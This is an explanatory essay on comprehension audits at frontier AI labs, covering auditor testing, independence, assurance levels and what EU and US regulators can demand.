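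An exercise that takes less work could cover decisions that no auditor examines. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a register in which the person making a decision lists each thing they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. They can record a gap and move on if the decision doesn't depend on it, but otherwise they must "resolve, defer with warrant, or do not decide". In the paper's example, an assessor understood what a set of oversight controls was for but had no evidence that they performed as claimed, so the gap blocked the decision. The register depends on people noticing and admitting what they don't know, so it can't replace questions from someone else.

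The most serious objection to comprehension audits is that nobody has tried them at a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues' pilot would impose no restrictions on the lab. It would measure whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, whether they can prepare within the budget, and whether warning signs such as a drop in the number of review comments predict gaps in understanding. But if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

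A lab could reduce this uncertainty by testing the auditors as it tests reviewers. It could ask a few researchers to spend an hour studying an agent's summary of a project they had no part in, then defend the project to the auditors as if it were their own. The auditors wouldn't know which sessions were fake. If they passed most of the fake sessions, their approval of real teams would mean very little.

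### Who should do the auditing

An internal audit team can start soonest because it already knows the systems and has access to them. Former researchers can add useful knowledge as long as they don't audit their own work. But the team's members work for the same company as the people waiting to release a model, which puts pressure on the audit. A lab can reduce that pressure by having the team report to the board instead of the head of research.

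Outside auditors can deliver bad news more freely, but they need time and access. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this. Neither commitment includes testing what people understand.

Auditors' access determines what they can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of a company's safety and security. It also gives cost estimates, with very high uncertainty.

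| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, training samples and staff interviews | Carelessness, and policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
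| AAL-3, high | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

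An AAL-1 audit would not expose nominal review, because the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. If the policy requires a person to approve every training change and the records contain an approver's name for each one, the company will appear to comply. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors compare the policy with what people do, and Bodkin and colleagues think it provides enough access for comprehension audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

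A management certificate is much weaker evidence that the review is real. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work.

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially because there are so few frontier labs. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, set standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people moving between labs and audit firms. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Bodkin and colleagues go further, preferring mandatory audits in which the lab has no say in choosing the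 auditor.

To be independent, auditors must also be free to report what they find. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that auditors can see important evidence and still be unable to publish it. Brundage and colleagues accept that public reports may leave out sensitive details, but want the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full version. They think an auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. For a comprehension audit, the lab could publish the number of audits, the grades and the time taken to correct failures without disclosing anything about its training methods.

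### What authorities can demand

Governments could place their own evaluators inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would do. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for income, but the government would have to find people who know enough to question a frontier researcher.

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can also request access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

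These powers exist to check whether developers comply with the Act, which largely exempts research before release. Developers must document how they trained a model covered by the Act, so the Commission could reasonably ask who approved a grader used in that training. It is much less clear that the Commission could demand the same records for a model that a lab has used only internally, even if that model's agents wrote the grader.

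American state laws rely more on what companies report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of the internal risks. The law doesn't provide for inspectors to question the researchers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite both acts, know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building before development can continue.

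For now, a lab that wants outsiders to trust its comprehension audits has to give the auditors a contractual right to choose which contributions to examine, call in the people responsible at short notice, and publish the grade even if the lab redacts the reasons.
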